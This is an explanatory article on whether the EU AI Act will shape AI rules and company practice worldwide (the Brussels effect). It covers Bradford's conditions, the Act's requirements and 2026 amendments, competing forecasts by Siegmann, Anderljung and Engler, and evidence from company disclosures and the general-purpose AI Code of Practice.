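# The Brussels effect for AI: will EU regulation set global standards?

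## What the Brussels effect is and what the AI Act requires

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules to places where EU law does not require them. It is called de facto when companies follow EU rules outside the EU although no law there requires it, and de jure when governments outside the EU adopt rules influenced by EU rules. Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, coined the term in a 2012 law review article, naming the effect after the city where most EU institutions sit. She developed the argument further in her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020).

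The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 or the AI Act, entered into force in August 2024. The European Parliament's briefing *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) calls it the world's first binding "horizontal" AI regulation, meaning that it covers AI across different sectors. Hopes that EU rules on AI would have influence abroad are older than the law. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, about to become president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), and Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, called for an AI counterpart to the EU's data protection law, which had already changed practice in much of the world. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), which was based on the Commission's 2021 draft, tentatively concluded that parts of the Act would probably spread both through companies' practices and through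 other countries' laws, though critics have expected much less influence.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford's argument starts with a foreign company that has decided to sell in the EU and so must make a version of its product that meets EU rules. The company can sell that version everywhere, or keep a second, cheaper or less restricted version for other markets. If two versions cost more than one, it sells the compliant version everywhere, and the EU rule shapes products abroad without any other government having to act.

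According to Bradford, this happens when five conditions hold:

- **Market size.** The EU must have enough customers, with enough money, that a company would rather bear the cost of compliance than give them up.
- **Regulatory capacity.** The EU needs the expertise to write detailed rules and the legal power to punish companies that break them. A large market with weak regulators would export little.
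- **Strict standards.** The EU rule has to be stricter than the rules elsewhere. A company that meets the strictest rule will usually meet the laxer ones too, so it can standardise on the strict one.
- **Targets that cannot easily move away.** Consumers stay where they are, so a company cannot escape a consumer protection rule by moving its headquarters. Capital is different: a bank can shift some business to another financial centre when one tightens its rules.
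- **Products that are costly to split by market.** Legal, technical or economic obstacles must make it unattractive to produce to one standard for the EU and to another elsewhere.

Whether a company applies EU rules worldwide depends largely on the cost of maintaining separate versions of its product. The other conditions mostly explain why a company complies within the EU, and one that can maintain two versions cheaply may comply only there. This condition is hard to judge for software in general. A website can show a consent notice only to visitors with European internet addresses at almost no cost, but a developer who has to change the data behind a model may need to train the model again. Siegmann and Anderljung later recast the last two conditions as how demand responds to compliance and how much differentiation costs.

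In Bradford's account, a de facto effect can also lead to a de jure one. An exporter that has already paid to meet EU rules competes at home against firms that have not, so it has a reason to lobby its own government for similar rules. Governments may copy EU law for other reasons, such as respect for its quality or pressure in trade talks.

### The precedent in data protection

The usual precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and began to apply in May 2018. It gives people rights over data about them, including the rights to have it erased and to take a copy to another service (portability).

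Some companies extended these rights beyond the EU. Microsoft announced in 2018 that it would do so for its customers worldwide, and Facebook said it would apply parts of the GDPR globally. Siegmann and Anderljung write that the GDPR gave companies an incentive to change products they offered in several countries outside the EU. The effect was partial, since companies could extend only some of the law, as Facebook did. California's 2018 privacy law, which included similar rights and was due to take effect in January 2020, may also have contributed to later changes in the US.

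The evidence of a Brussels effect is stronger among governments. Brazil passed a general data protection law modelled largely on the GDPR in 2018, Kenya and Thailand followed with laws in 2019, and China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 borrows several GDPR concepts. One reason to copy the GDPR is that it lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection the Commission has judged adequate, so passing a similar law may bring a country's companies a concrete benefit. The AI Act offers no such status, so governments lack this reason to copy it.

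### Legal reach is a different thing

People often use "Brussels effect" for any influence of EU law abroad. The independent scholar Graham Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, considers this too loose and distinguishes four kinds of influence: EU law applies directly to companies outside the EU; foreign legislatures emulate EU law; companies voluntarily extend EU rules to their global operations; and EU standards enter international agreements or technical standards, which countries then adopt into national law. Voluntary extension by companies is Bradford's main and original meaning, in which "market forces alone are often sufficient" to turn an EU standard into a global one. Emulation by foreign legislatures is the de jure effect, and adoption through treaties and technical standards is an indirect version of it.

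Greenleaf's remaining category, direct application, is the extraterritorial scope of EU law. Greenleaf classes it as a de jure Brussels effect, but it falls outside the definition given at the start because EU law itself imposes the requirements. The AI Act has considerable extraterritorial scope. It covers providers (the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name) that sell in the EU, wherever they are based. Under Article 2, it also covers providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) in other countries when the system's output "is used in the Union".

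Suppose a US company makes software that ranks job applicants. If an employer in Lyon uses the rankings, the Act applies even if the software runs on a server in Virginia, so the company is legally required to comply. If an employer in Ohio uses the software to fill a job in Ohio, the Act does not apply. There is a de facto effect only if the company gives the Ohio employer the same activity logs and human controls when no US law requires them. A press release announcing that a US firm "complies with the AI Act" is not evidence of this effect, because the firm may be complying only where the Act applies.

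The distinction is harder to make for large language models, because a developer typically tests and documents a model once and then serves it to customers everywhere. EU law requires the testing, but users in Brazil get the tested model too. It seems reasonable to count this as a de facto effect only to the extent that the developer could have offered Brazil an untested model and would have done so without the EU rule. Outsiders can't easily establish that, particularly when developers had safety testing programmes before the Act existed.

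### What the Act requires

The Act sorts AI systems by risk and has separate rules for the models they are built on. It prohibits the highest-risk practices, of which the European Commission currently counts nine, eight in the Act as adopted and one added in 2026. They include social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases and, with some exceptions, police use of real-time facial recognition in public places. The Act introduces no rules for the lowest-risk systems, which include spam filters, video games and most other AI in use in the EU.

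High-risk systems, between these extremes, face the longest list of duties. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already regulates and requires an outside body to assess, such as a medical device or a lift. It can also be high-risk because it is used for a purpose on a list of sensitive uses, which covers hiring and worker management, exam scoring, credit scoring, border control, policing, courts, critical infrastructure and biometric identification. A provider can exempt a listed system by concluding that it poses no significant risk, but must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database.

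Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must assess and reduce its risks, use data of good enough quality to limit discriminatory results, and build in logging so that authorities can trace what the system did. The provider must also write detailed technical documentation, give deployers clear information, make human oversight possible, and reach a high level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must then pass a conformity assessment against these requirements, which the provider carries out itself for most uses on the list. Outside bodies are involved mainly for biometric systems and regulated products. Siegmann and Anderljung reported an estimate that 5–15% of the EU's AI market would fall into the draft Act's high-risk class.

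Transparency duties apply to a wider set of systems. People must be able to tell when they are talking to a machine. Providers of generative AI must mark its output as artificial, and deployers must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can be adapted to many uses, in two tiers. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, describes the requirements as limited for ordinary models and stricter for those with "systemic risk". All providers must prepare technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though the Act relaxes some of these requirements for open-source models. Providers of systemic-risk models must also assess and mitigate the dangers their models pose. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more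 than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can show that they comply.

The EU AI Act's *Chapter XII* sets a maximum fine for prohibited practices of €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 101* summary gives a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the percentages apply to worldwide turnover, a company with modest EU sales could be fined more than it earns there. This gives companies a strong reason to comply, but it may also lead some to stay out of the EU, in which case they would not carry its rules into other markets.

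### What changed after the 2022 forecasts

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote about the 2021 draft of the AI Act, and the final law differs from it. The largest addition concerns general-purpose models, which they call "foundation models". The draft had no specific duties for these models and did not class them as high-risk. Siegmann and Anderljung thought it might still affect them indirectly, since their developers would want customers' products to satisfy EU rules by default, and noted that legislators might yet add requirements. Legislators added them after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had made these models the centre of public attention. The Act now places duties directly on a small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, that sell much the same model around the world.

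Negotiators also lengthened the list of prohibitions, raised the top fine above the draft's €30 million or 6% of turnover, and exempted listed systems that pose no significant risk from the high-risk class. Forecasts about high-risk systems therefore cover somewhat fewer products than they did in 2022.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, brought a further revision in 2026. Its AI part, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start, and postponed them. The preamble attributes the postponement to delays in producing technical standards, which tell companies how to comply in practice, and in setting up the national authorities meant to supervise them. That summer, only five member states had notified the Commission of their designated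 contact points, and three more notifications awaited final national decisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). This complicates the case for a Brussels effect, because the theory counts regulatory capacity among its conditions.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose AI models |
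| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; Commission power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; marking of output by generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
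| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

Besides moving dates, the Omnibus added a ninth prohibition, which bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including systems whose makers failed to take reasonable precautions against such use. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), machinery no longer falls directly under the Act's high-risk rules, and the Commission will write corresponding requirements into machinery law instead. Mid-sized companies gain some of the relief that small ones already had, and the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, gains wider powers over systems built on general-purpose models. The Future of Privacy Forum judges that the Omnibus left the core obligations intact.

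One clause lets a provider that has lawfully put a high-risk system on the EU market before the new dates keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A maker of a stable product could rely on this for years, unlike a software company that regularly reworks its system.

As of December 2026, the AI Act's prohibitions, transparency duties and rules for new general-purpose models bind companies, but its duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Anything a company has done to meet the high-risk duties, in the EU or elsewhere, is preparation. Yet Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect particularly likely for high-risk systems, especially those of large US technology companies.

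## Why Siegmann and Anderljung expected part of the Act to spread

Siegmann and Anderljung, then at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, based that forecast on a comparison of the profits a company could expect from each way of responding to the Act. They worked from the 2021 draft and considered one type of rule at a time.

Siegmann and Anderljung use "Brussels effect" more loosely than Bradford does. They count any spread of regulation from the EU, even if it is partial or not driven by market forces. If a company adopted only the Act's documentation rules worldwide, they would call that a weak Brussels effect. Their forecast is therefore easier to satisfy than a claim that the Act will become the world's standard, and a sceptic who expects only limited influence may disagree with them less than it first appears. However, they count a foreign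 law that resembles the Act only if the EU helped to cause it, because governments facing the same technology may arrive at similar rules on their own.

### Two decisions and five factors

Bradford's argument starts with a company that has already decided to sell in the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung first ask whether the company would stay in the market when the EU tightens its rules, and then whether it would sell one version of its product everywhere or a separate version in the EU. In practice, the company makes both decisions together, since it might stay only because it can produce a separate EU version cheaply.

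Five factors shape these decisions, and each develops one of Bradford's conditions. Bradford considers only the size of the EU market, but Siegmann and Anderljung also consider its structure. A large market in absolute terms gives companies a reason to stay, while a large share of the world market makes it less worthwhile to build a separate version for everyone else. The industry must also contain companies that sell in several regions. EU chemicals regulation spread widely because the chemical industry is global, but EU rules for metals did not, because most metal companies sell regionally. It helps if the companies are few and large, because they can then make the same change together and none is put at a disadvantage. Google and Facebook, for example, both applied the EU's code on illegal hate speech worldwide.

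Siegmann and Anderljung largely keep Bradford's stringency condition, but EU rules need to be stricter only in some respects. They broaden regulatory capacity to include expertise, consistency across member states, the power to punish and the advantage of regulating first. A well-drafted rule costs less to follow, which makes companies more willing to stay in the EU market and to apply the rule elsewhere. They had doubts about the EU's capacity to regulate AI. The draft Act required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which is close to impossible, and the Commission expected each member state to hire only 1 to 25 extra people to enforce the law.

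Siegmann and Anderljung treat Bradford's condition that targets cannot move away as a question of elasticity, meaning how much buyers and sellers change their behaviour when compliance raises a product's price or lowers its quality. European consumers will not move abroad to use a cheaper AI product, though a manufacturer might build its next factory elsewhere and a start-up might launch in other markets first. Customers outside the EU have more alternatives, because they can also buy products that never had to comply. They may still prefer a compliant product if they take EU compliance as a sign of quality, as buyers in Australia and New Zealand do with the CE mark, the label for products that meet EU safety rules.

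The last factor is the cost of differentiation. Bradford asks whether a company can divide its production between standards, while Siegmann and Anderljung ask whether maintaining two versions costs more than selling the compliant one to everyone.

### When one version pays

They express the second decision as an inequality. In symbols, a company sells its EU-compliant version elsewhere if

*R*<sub>c</sub> − *V* > *R*<sub>n</sub> − *L* − *D*

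Every term refers to business outside the EU. *R*<sub>c</sub> is revenue from the compliant version, and *V* is the extra variable cost of compliance, which grows with sales. *R*<sub>n</sub> is revenue from a non-compliant version, *L* is the cost of making that version comply with other countries' laws, and *D* is the cost of maintaining a second product.

The inequality leaves out the one-off cost of meeting EU rules, because a company that stays in the EU pays it whether it makes one version or two. An expensive redesign may drive a company out of the EU, but it gives a company that stays no reason to make a separate version for other markets. The inequality also relies on the simplifying assumption that a product that satisfies the EU satisfies every other government. If another country passed an incompatible law, the company would need two versions whatever they cost.

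To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a company would earn €98 million outside the EU with the compliant version and €100 million with a non-compliant one, and that compliance there would cost €3 million. If a second version costs €7 million in total, the company makes more with one version (€95 million against €93 million). If a second version costs €1 million, it makes more with two (€99 million against €95 million). Two versions are more profitable when the second costs less than €5 million, the sum of the €2 million in lost revenue and the €3 million cost of compliance.

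In the same example, the choice depends on the EU's share of the market. If the company's business outside the EU were ten times larger, compliance there would cost €30 million and lose €20 million in revenue, while a second version might still cost €7 million. The company would then earn €993 million with two versions and €950 million with one. Customers' opinions can also reverse the result. In the original case, where the second version costs €1 million, a compliant product that foreign buyers trusted enough to bring in €103 million would earn €100 million after costs, so the company would sell it everywhere.

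### Early forking

The cost of a second product depends largely on how early in development the two versions must diverge. Siegmann and Anderljung call an early split "early forking". A developer typically designs a system, gathers data, trains a model, fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular use), tests it and builds an interface. Suppose the data used to train a hiring system underrepresent some groups. To comply, the developer may have to collect new data and train the model again. Keeping the old version for other countries would then mean maintaining two data sets and two models. Once the developer has paid for the better data, it may cost little more to use them everywhere, provided the model does not become less accurate.

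A notice telling people that they are talking to a chatbot requires only a change to the interface, and a company can show it only to EU visitors. Tesla similarly used a software update to reduce what Autopilot could do in Europe, in order to comply with a 2018 revision of European rules on driver assistance, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Even a product with enormous development costs can be cheap to adapt for one market if the regulated feature is in software that the maker can switch off.

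Many requirements lie between these cases. A developer might meet them by fine-tuning a finished model or filtering its outputs, or might have to change the original training. Siegmann and Anderljung treated this as an open empirical question. Their analysis implies that better methods of adjusting models after training would weaken the de facto effect, because a second version of a model would be cheaper to produce.

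Compliance can also have high variable costs, even when software costs almost nothing to copy. Human oversight may require more staff as the number of customers grows, as content moderation does at social media companies. Facebook used 15,000–35,000 people for moderation, according to one 2021 estimate. A quality management system, by contrast, is mostly a fixed cost, and a company that has one for Europe can often use it worldwide. A study for the Commission estimated that a system would cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain.

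Some strict rules could even limit their own spread. The draft required training data to take account of the geographical setting in which a high-risk system would operate. If regulators interpreted this as requiring European data, companies would have to build a separate European system and would lose much of the saving from offering a single version.

### How much of the market is at stake

Siegmann and Anderljung judged that the EU made up at least 15% of the world AI market. They based this on three rough measures: Europe's share of AI spending in 2021 (about 20%), the EU's share of the software market (about 22%) and its share of world GDP (about 15%). Their concluding chapter gives a range of 5–20% without explaining the difference.

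Only part of this market faces the strictest rules. If 5–15% of EU systems are high-risk, as estimated, these shares imply that high-risk systems sold in the EU make up roughly 1–3% of the world market. But a company cares about the EU's share of sales for its own product, which can be large even though the overall share seems a narrow base for a global standard. Europe is one of the largest consumers of medical devices, for example.

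Siegmann and Anderljung used the Commission's estimate that compliance would cost 6–10% of the investment in developing a high-risk system. The Commission called this a theoretical maximum because it assumed that companies did not already meet any of the requirements. An earlier study ordered by the Commission put the cost at up to 17%. Both figures include one-off costs, which affect whether a company stays in the EU market. The choice between selling one version everywhere and making a separate one for the EU depends on the compliance costs that recur outside the EU, which neither figure shows separately.

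### The predictions, rule by rule

Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect was more likely because large multinationals dominate the AI industry. However, many of the uses the Act classes as high-risk are by governments or in regional markets, which weakened the case. Their forecasts therefore vary considerably by type of rule.

| Type of rule in the 2021 draft | De facto effect? |
|---|---|
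| Ban on manipulation | Perhaps, if recommendation algorithms might count as manipulative and would need fundamental changes |
| Bans on social scoring and real-time biometric identification | Likely not, as these mainly concern governments, though selling such products elsewhere could harm a company's reputation |
| High-risk: products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices, toys and machinery | Likely, as long as the requirements are new |
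| High-risk: hiring, firing and allocating tasks | Plausible, depending on whether customers see compliance as a benefit and how regional the industry is |
| High-risk: remote biometric systems; also legal technology | Perhaps, if the EU's requirements become the gold standard |
| High-risk: mostly regional or government uses, such as infrastructure, education, finance and policing | Likely not, unless supply becomes global or the requirements become the gold standard |
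| General-purpose systems and foundation models | Likely for some, depending on the size of the high-risk market, the final law and the need for early forking |
| Transparency duties | Likely for some, with a strength that depends on whether customers see disclosure as a sign of quality |

Medical devices illustrate the reasoning best. Manufacturers tend to design one product that meets both EU and US requirements, which are generally the strictest. They spend much of their development budget on studies of safety and effectiveness, and they might have to repeat those studies for a separate version.

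Siegmann and Anderljung thought the Act's risk management, documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems were reasonably likely to spread. Few customers would object to receiving documentation that a company has already written for Europe. The risk management requirements could also have an indirect effect. A company that finds a fault in its European product may feel obliged to fix it in the US too, because a court there could otherwise hold that it knew of the danger. They also thought some companies might instead separate their products and risk teams so that a fault found in Europe did not implicate the rest of the business.

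Siegmann and Anderljung describe the spread of transparency duties as "likely for some", but elsewhere in the same work they expect "only a very weak" effect because a company can easily show a notice only to EU users. Alex Engler, who published a rival forecast with the Brookings Institution in June 2022, thought these disclosures were more likely to spread.

Whether the rules for general-purpose models would spread depended largely on the final law. In May 2022 the French government, then chairing the Council, proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that others could put to high-risk uses. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a Brussels effect plausible for large companies' systems if something similar became law. Even without such a law, a business building a hiring tool on a language model might contractually require the model's developer to supply a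 compliant model or information about its training. The developer could instead forbid such uses, as OpenAI did when it barred customers from using GPT-3 to decide eligibility for credit, employment or housing. Siegmann and Anderljung repeated the forecast in *The Brussels Effect and AI* (2023), after legislators had proposed specific requirements for these models. The final Act sets separate requirements for general-purpose models instead of applying some of the high-risk ones, so the 2022 prediction does not directly apply to it.

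### Four routes into foreign law

They found a de jure effect harder to forecast. They were unsure whether the bans and transparency duties would influence foreign law, and noted that a 2018 California law already required some bots to identify themselves, so similar rules elsewhere might be influenced more by California than by the EU. Other jurisdictions seemed more likely to copy the requirements for high-risk systems, and they suggested that this could be the Act's most important effect.

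They expected imitation to be the most influential route. A government may copy EU rules because it expects them to work or has seen them work. The EU was ahead of other large jurisdictions in proposing a comprehensive law, it actively promotes its rules, and its earlier ideas had already spread. Many concepts from its 2019 ethics guidelines on "trustworthy AI" appeared in the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 42 countries signed those principles. But signing principles commits a government to much less than passing a law, and Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledged that similar regulation might not follow. They thought other countries would be more likely to copy the Act's list of what a responsible developer must do than its overall structure, since many governments prefer to regulate AI sector by sector.

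EU rules could also plausibly spread through international bodies. The EU has long had influence in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), partly because its system for writing product standards is more centralised than that of the US. But the US and China had come to see AI standards as a matter of national security and were getting more involved in writing them. The EU's preference for strict rules could also leave it in a minority when members vote.

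Bradford describes lobbying by companies that already follow EU rules, which depends on a de facto effect. Siegmann and Anderljung expected such lobbying if a de facto effect occurred, but were unsure that it would succeed. Executives of Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft had called for a US privacy law after the GDPR took effect, but the only clear case of success the pair found for an EU rule was an environmental management scheme that became the model for an ISO standard in 1996.

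Siegmann and Anderljung thought trade conditions were the least likely way for the Act to spread, because they doubted it would reward countries with equivalent rules the way the GDPR and some EU financial laws do.

### The United States and China

Many technology companies serve both the American and European markets, which makes a de facto effect in the US more likely. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the Act was unlikely to influence federal law directly, because Congress has seldom copied EU regulation. Chemical regulation is a partial exception, since reformers in several states and in Washington cited the EU's rules.

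If EU-like rules did reach federal law, they thought the states, notably California, would probably adopt them first. Companies might oppose an AI law while a state was considering it, then press for a federal version once it had passed, so that competitors in other states faced the same costs. US environmental rules have often spread from the states to the federal level in this way.

For China, Siegmann and Anderljung reversed their forecast and expected the Act to influence law more than companies. Chinese legislators had drawn on EU rules for competition, chemicals and data protection, among other subjects. By 2022, however, China had adopted its own regulation of recommendation algorithms and proposed rules for AI-generated content, which left less for it to borrow. They also did not expect China to copy limits on state surveillance. They thought a de facto effect was less likely because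 the largest Chinese technology companies mostly did not operate abroad, and those that did tended to have separate products for foreign markets already.

Siegmann and Anderljung did not expect American or Chinese rules to spread further than European ones. They doubted that the US would adopt stricter rules than the EU. Since about the 1990s it had generally regulated risks from business less strictly, and White House guidance from 2020 told agencies to avoid a "precautionary approach" to AI. China might well regulate private companies more strictly than the EU, but many global companies already sold a separate product there, and few would want a reputation for exporting Chinese censorship. They thought a smaller "Beijing effect" was still possible, through Chinese exports or through governments that share the Communist Party's regulatory aims.

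### Why it mattered, and whether it would be good

If the Act spreads, the quality of its drafting will affect people outside the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung concluded that EU legislators should take particular care to address the risks of AI and to write rules that can adapt as the technology advances. Foreign governments and companies would have a reason to take part in EU lawmaking. Researchers could help by working on topics like robustness and explainability, because the Act's requirements needed technical content that did not yet exist.

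Siegmann and Anderljung also leaned towards thinking that a strong Brussels effect would be welcome, with perhaps 75% confidence. The main argument in favour is that governments and companies might otherwise compete by lowering their standards, whereas a Brussels effect gives companies a commercial reason to do more than local law requires. Similar rules in many countries could also help developers and governments agree on what the risks are and how to reduce them.

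Siegmann and Anderljung saw risks in the EU's rules spreading. A widely copied rule is harder to correct if it turns out to be bad, governments learn less when they all try the same thing, and the EU's approach might displace a better one. They also worried that the effect might be uneven, constraining American companies more than Chinese ones. They were more confident about improving the EU's rules than about helping them spread, and they expected improving them to be worth more.

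## Do companies apply the Act's rules outside the EU?

The best case against a de facto effect starts from the fact that companies can vary software from country to country more easily than they can vary factory goods. Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, made this case in the June 2022 Brookings paper *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. Engler examined, for each of the draft Act's main duties, how the companies concerned build and sell their systems. He predicted substantial worldwide change only where a system is part of an international platform or a mass-produced product.

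A developer of hiring software, for example, may build a separate model for each job opening, using local data in the local language, so it has no single product to standardise. Engler expected such a developer to follow the Act for models used in the EU and to choose which of its rules to follow elsewhere. It might keep activity logs everywhere, because it can reuse the logging code and may find the logs useful. It would have little reason to pay for human oversight, quality management or careful data cleaning outside the EU, where each extra model would add to its costs and no authority would check for compliance.

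By contrast, LinkedIn's algorithms for placing job advertisements and recommending candidates learn from one worldwide network of users, so a change in how the company builds or documents them affects all its users. Worker-management software falls between the two cases. A multinational with staff in the EU needs a compliant system there, and the vendor might comply everywhere or charge more for use in the EU.

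Engler expected AI in regulated products to change worldwide, because a second production line is expensive. But he did not expect the EU to set the rules unilaterally, which his definition of a Brussels effect requires. American makers of medical devices, Japanese makers of robotic arms and Chinese carmakers already sell in the EU and would lobby over the details. The European bodies that write technical standards also work closely with international ones, which gives foreign companies and governments a way to influence the standards.

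The Act's disclosure duties would spread furthest outside the EU, though they would also matter least. A website owner would rather add a notice telling every visitor that the chatbot is a machine than build a separate chatbot for Europeans. But phone apps often come in national versions already, so their makers might add the notice only in Europe.

Most of this is still untested, because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest and the disclosure duties began only in August 2026. By then, more than 180 organisations had signed a separate voluntary code on transparency, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), but their commitments concern what they do in the EU.

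### Where Engler and Anderljung disagree

In November 2022, the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung hosted a debate on the question between Engler and Markus Anderljung, which it published as *Transkript zur SNV Policy Debatte "Der Brüssel-Effekt"*. Anderljung suggested early on that they might agree on the substance and differ only in how they summarized it.

Engler's predictions for high-risk systems were nearly the same as Siegmann and Anderljung's. All three expected manufacturers to avoid running two production lines, and thought the effect on Uber, whose algorithms assign rides to drivers, would depend on whether it runs one system worldwide or many local ones. Engler accepted that there would be an effect on medical devices, but pointed out that the US makes more medical technology than any other country, counts the EU as its biggest export market and already helps shape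 European standards. Engler said that whether to call the result a Brussels effect was a question of definition. It would count under the loose definition that Siegmann and Anderljung use.

Anderljung and Engler differed more sharply over general-purpose models. Anderljung thought these would probably need their own rules eventually, since a weakness in one model, such as poor cybersecurity, affects all the products that rely on it. Engler called the Council's proposal "deeply confused", arguing that it did not define the models properly and that standards for a model with countless uses would do little to make any one risky use safer. Engler preferred to put most of the legal responsibility on the company that uses a model for a high-risk purpose, and to make sure the developer gives that company the information it needs.

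That argument was about whether rules for general-purpose models were sensible. Anderljung thought a de facto Brussels effect was potentially likely for these models, while Engler's Brookings paper contains no forecast of whether the rules would spread. These rules are now the part of the Act with the most evidence about company behaviour.

### What companies say in their disclosures

The broadest evidence comes from *Responsible AI in practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026), which examines what 2,972 large companies around the world disclose about their use of AI. The study used a language model to extract answers from annual reports, policies and web pages, recording an answer only where a document contained explicit evidence. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct their own entries.

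The study found that few companies say they follow a formal framework for governing AI. Those that do name the AI Act most often. A risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, comes second, named by 12% of them. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, a Euronews article by Hajdari, reports that 47% of the companies citing the Act operate outside the EU.

| Group | Share | Approximate number of firms |
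|---|---|---|
| Companies in the sample | – | 2,972 |
| Say they follow a formal AI governance framework | 13% of the sample | 390 |
| Cite the AI Act as a framework | 53% of that group | 205 |
| Cite the Act and have headquarters outside the EU | 47% of those citing it | 96 |

The headline finding therefore concerns about 96 firms, or 3% of the sample. "Nearly half" is also less impressive than it sounds, because more than three-quarters of the companies in the study are based outside the EU. The sample has 676 companies from continental Europe, including some in non-EU countries such as Switzerland. If all 676 were EU firms, about 16% of EU firms would cite the Act, compared with about 4% of the rest, and the true gap must be at least that wide.

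Non-EU firms can face the same binding obligations under the Act as European ones, as Hajdari explains. Earlier in the same article, Hajdari writes that the non-EU firms citing the Act have "no legal obligation to follow it", but being headquartered outside the EU does not establish this. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO also note that the Act covers many non-EU companies.

The pattern of citations fits legal exposure at least as well as voluntary adoption. By Hajdari's figures, US companies make up 35% of the non-EU group, and just over half of those are in information technology. About another 24% come from European countries outside the EU, mainly the UK, Switzerland and Norway. One would expect these firms to have EU customers. Some may not know whether the Act binds them. One clause covers foreign providers when only a system's output is used in the EU, and the law firm Slaughter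 and May (2026) describes it as difficult. The law firm also points to official guidance on the limits of relying on terms of use to avoid the high-risk rules. A cautious company might follow the Act everywhere because its lawyers cannot rule out that it applies.

Companies may also cite the Act without changing their products. Human oversight is one of the Act's central requirements for high-risk systems, yet only 12.4% of all the companies in the study report a policy that a human must oversee their AI. On the other hand, the figures could undercount compliance, since a company may follow the Act's rules abroad without mentioning it. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, takes the study as a sign of a "global ripple effect" but argues that the real test is whether people can challenge harmful decisions, which counting citations cannot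 measure.

### The Code of Practice and company safety frameworks

Developers of general-purpose models tend to sell one product everywhere, and the Act's rules for new models have applied since August 2025. Most of the large Western developers have signed the Code of Practice. The European Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers the most advanced models, and Meta refused to sign. TechInformed reported that xAI described the rest of the Code as "overreach" and that Meta thought the Code too restrictive. It also reported that no Chinese company was on the initial list, and the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are still not on it.

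Companies had reasons to sign the Code that were unrelated to markets outside the EU. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* mentions that signing brings legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that developers who do not sign must show compliance by other means.

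The Code's requirements are nevertheless hard to confine to Europe. Signatories that make the most advanced models must write a safety and security framework that sets out how they will assess and limit severe risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that the framework must assign within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The company must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A developer could hardly appoint a risk manager only for the version of a model it offers in Europe. Most of these costs do not grow with sales, so applying the framework elsewhere adds little expense.

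Technical documentation is easier to divide between EU and non-EU markets. A developer must give some of it to the AI Office and some to companies that build on its model. The developer could give customers in Brazil the same information at almost no extra cost or withhold some of it, and signing the Code does not commit it to either choice.

Even if companies do apply their frameworks worldwide, the EU may not be the cause. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all before the Act entered into force and more than a year before the Code was ready. The Code therefore built on what the leading companies were already doing. It may since have influenced them in turn. Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI presented its safety, security and transparency work as aligned with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns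 safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). But outsiders will struggle to tell whether a company that claims alignment has changed its practices or only relabelled them. California now also requires safety disclosures from large developers, which makes the EU's influence even harder to isolate.

The EU may contribute mostly by making these frameworks harder to abandon. A company can weaken a voluntary policy whenever competitors pull ahead, but if it also relies on that policy to comply with the Act, weakening it carries a legal risk. If the company applies the same policy wherever it offers a model, users outside Europe benefit too. This would be a de facto Brussels effect, but it would be very hard to see because companies would keep doing what they already do.

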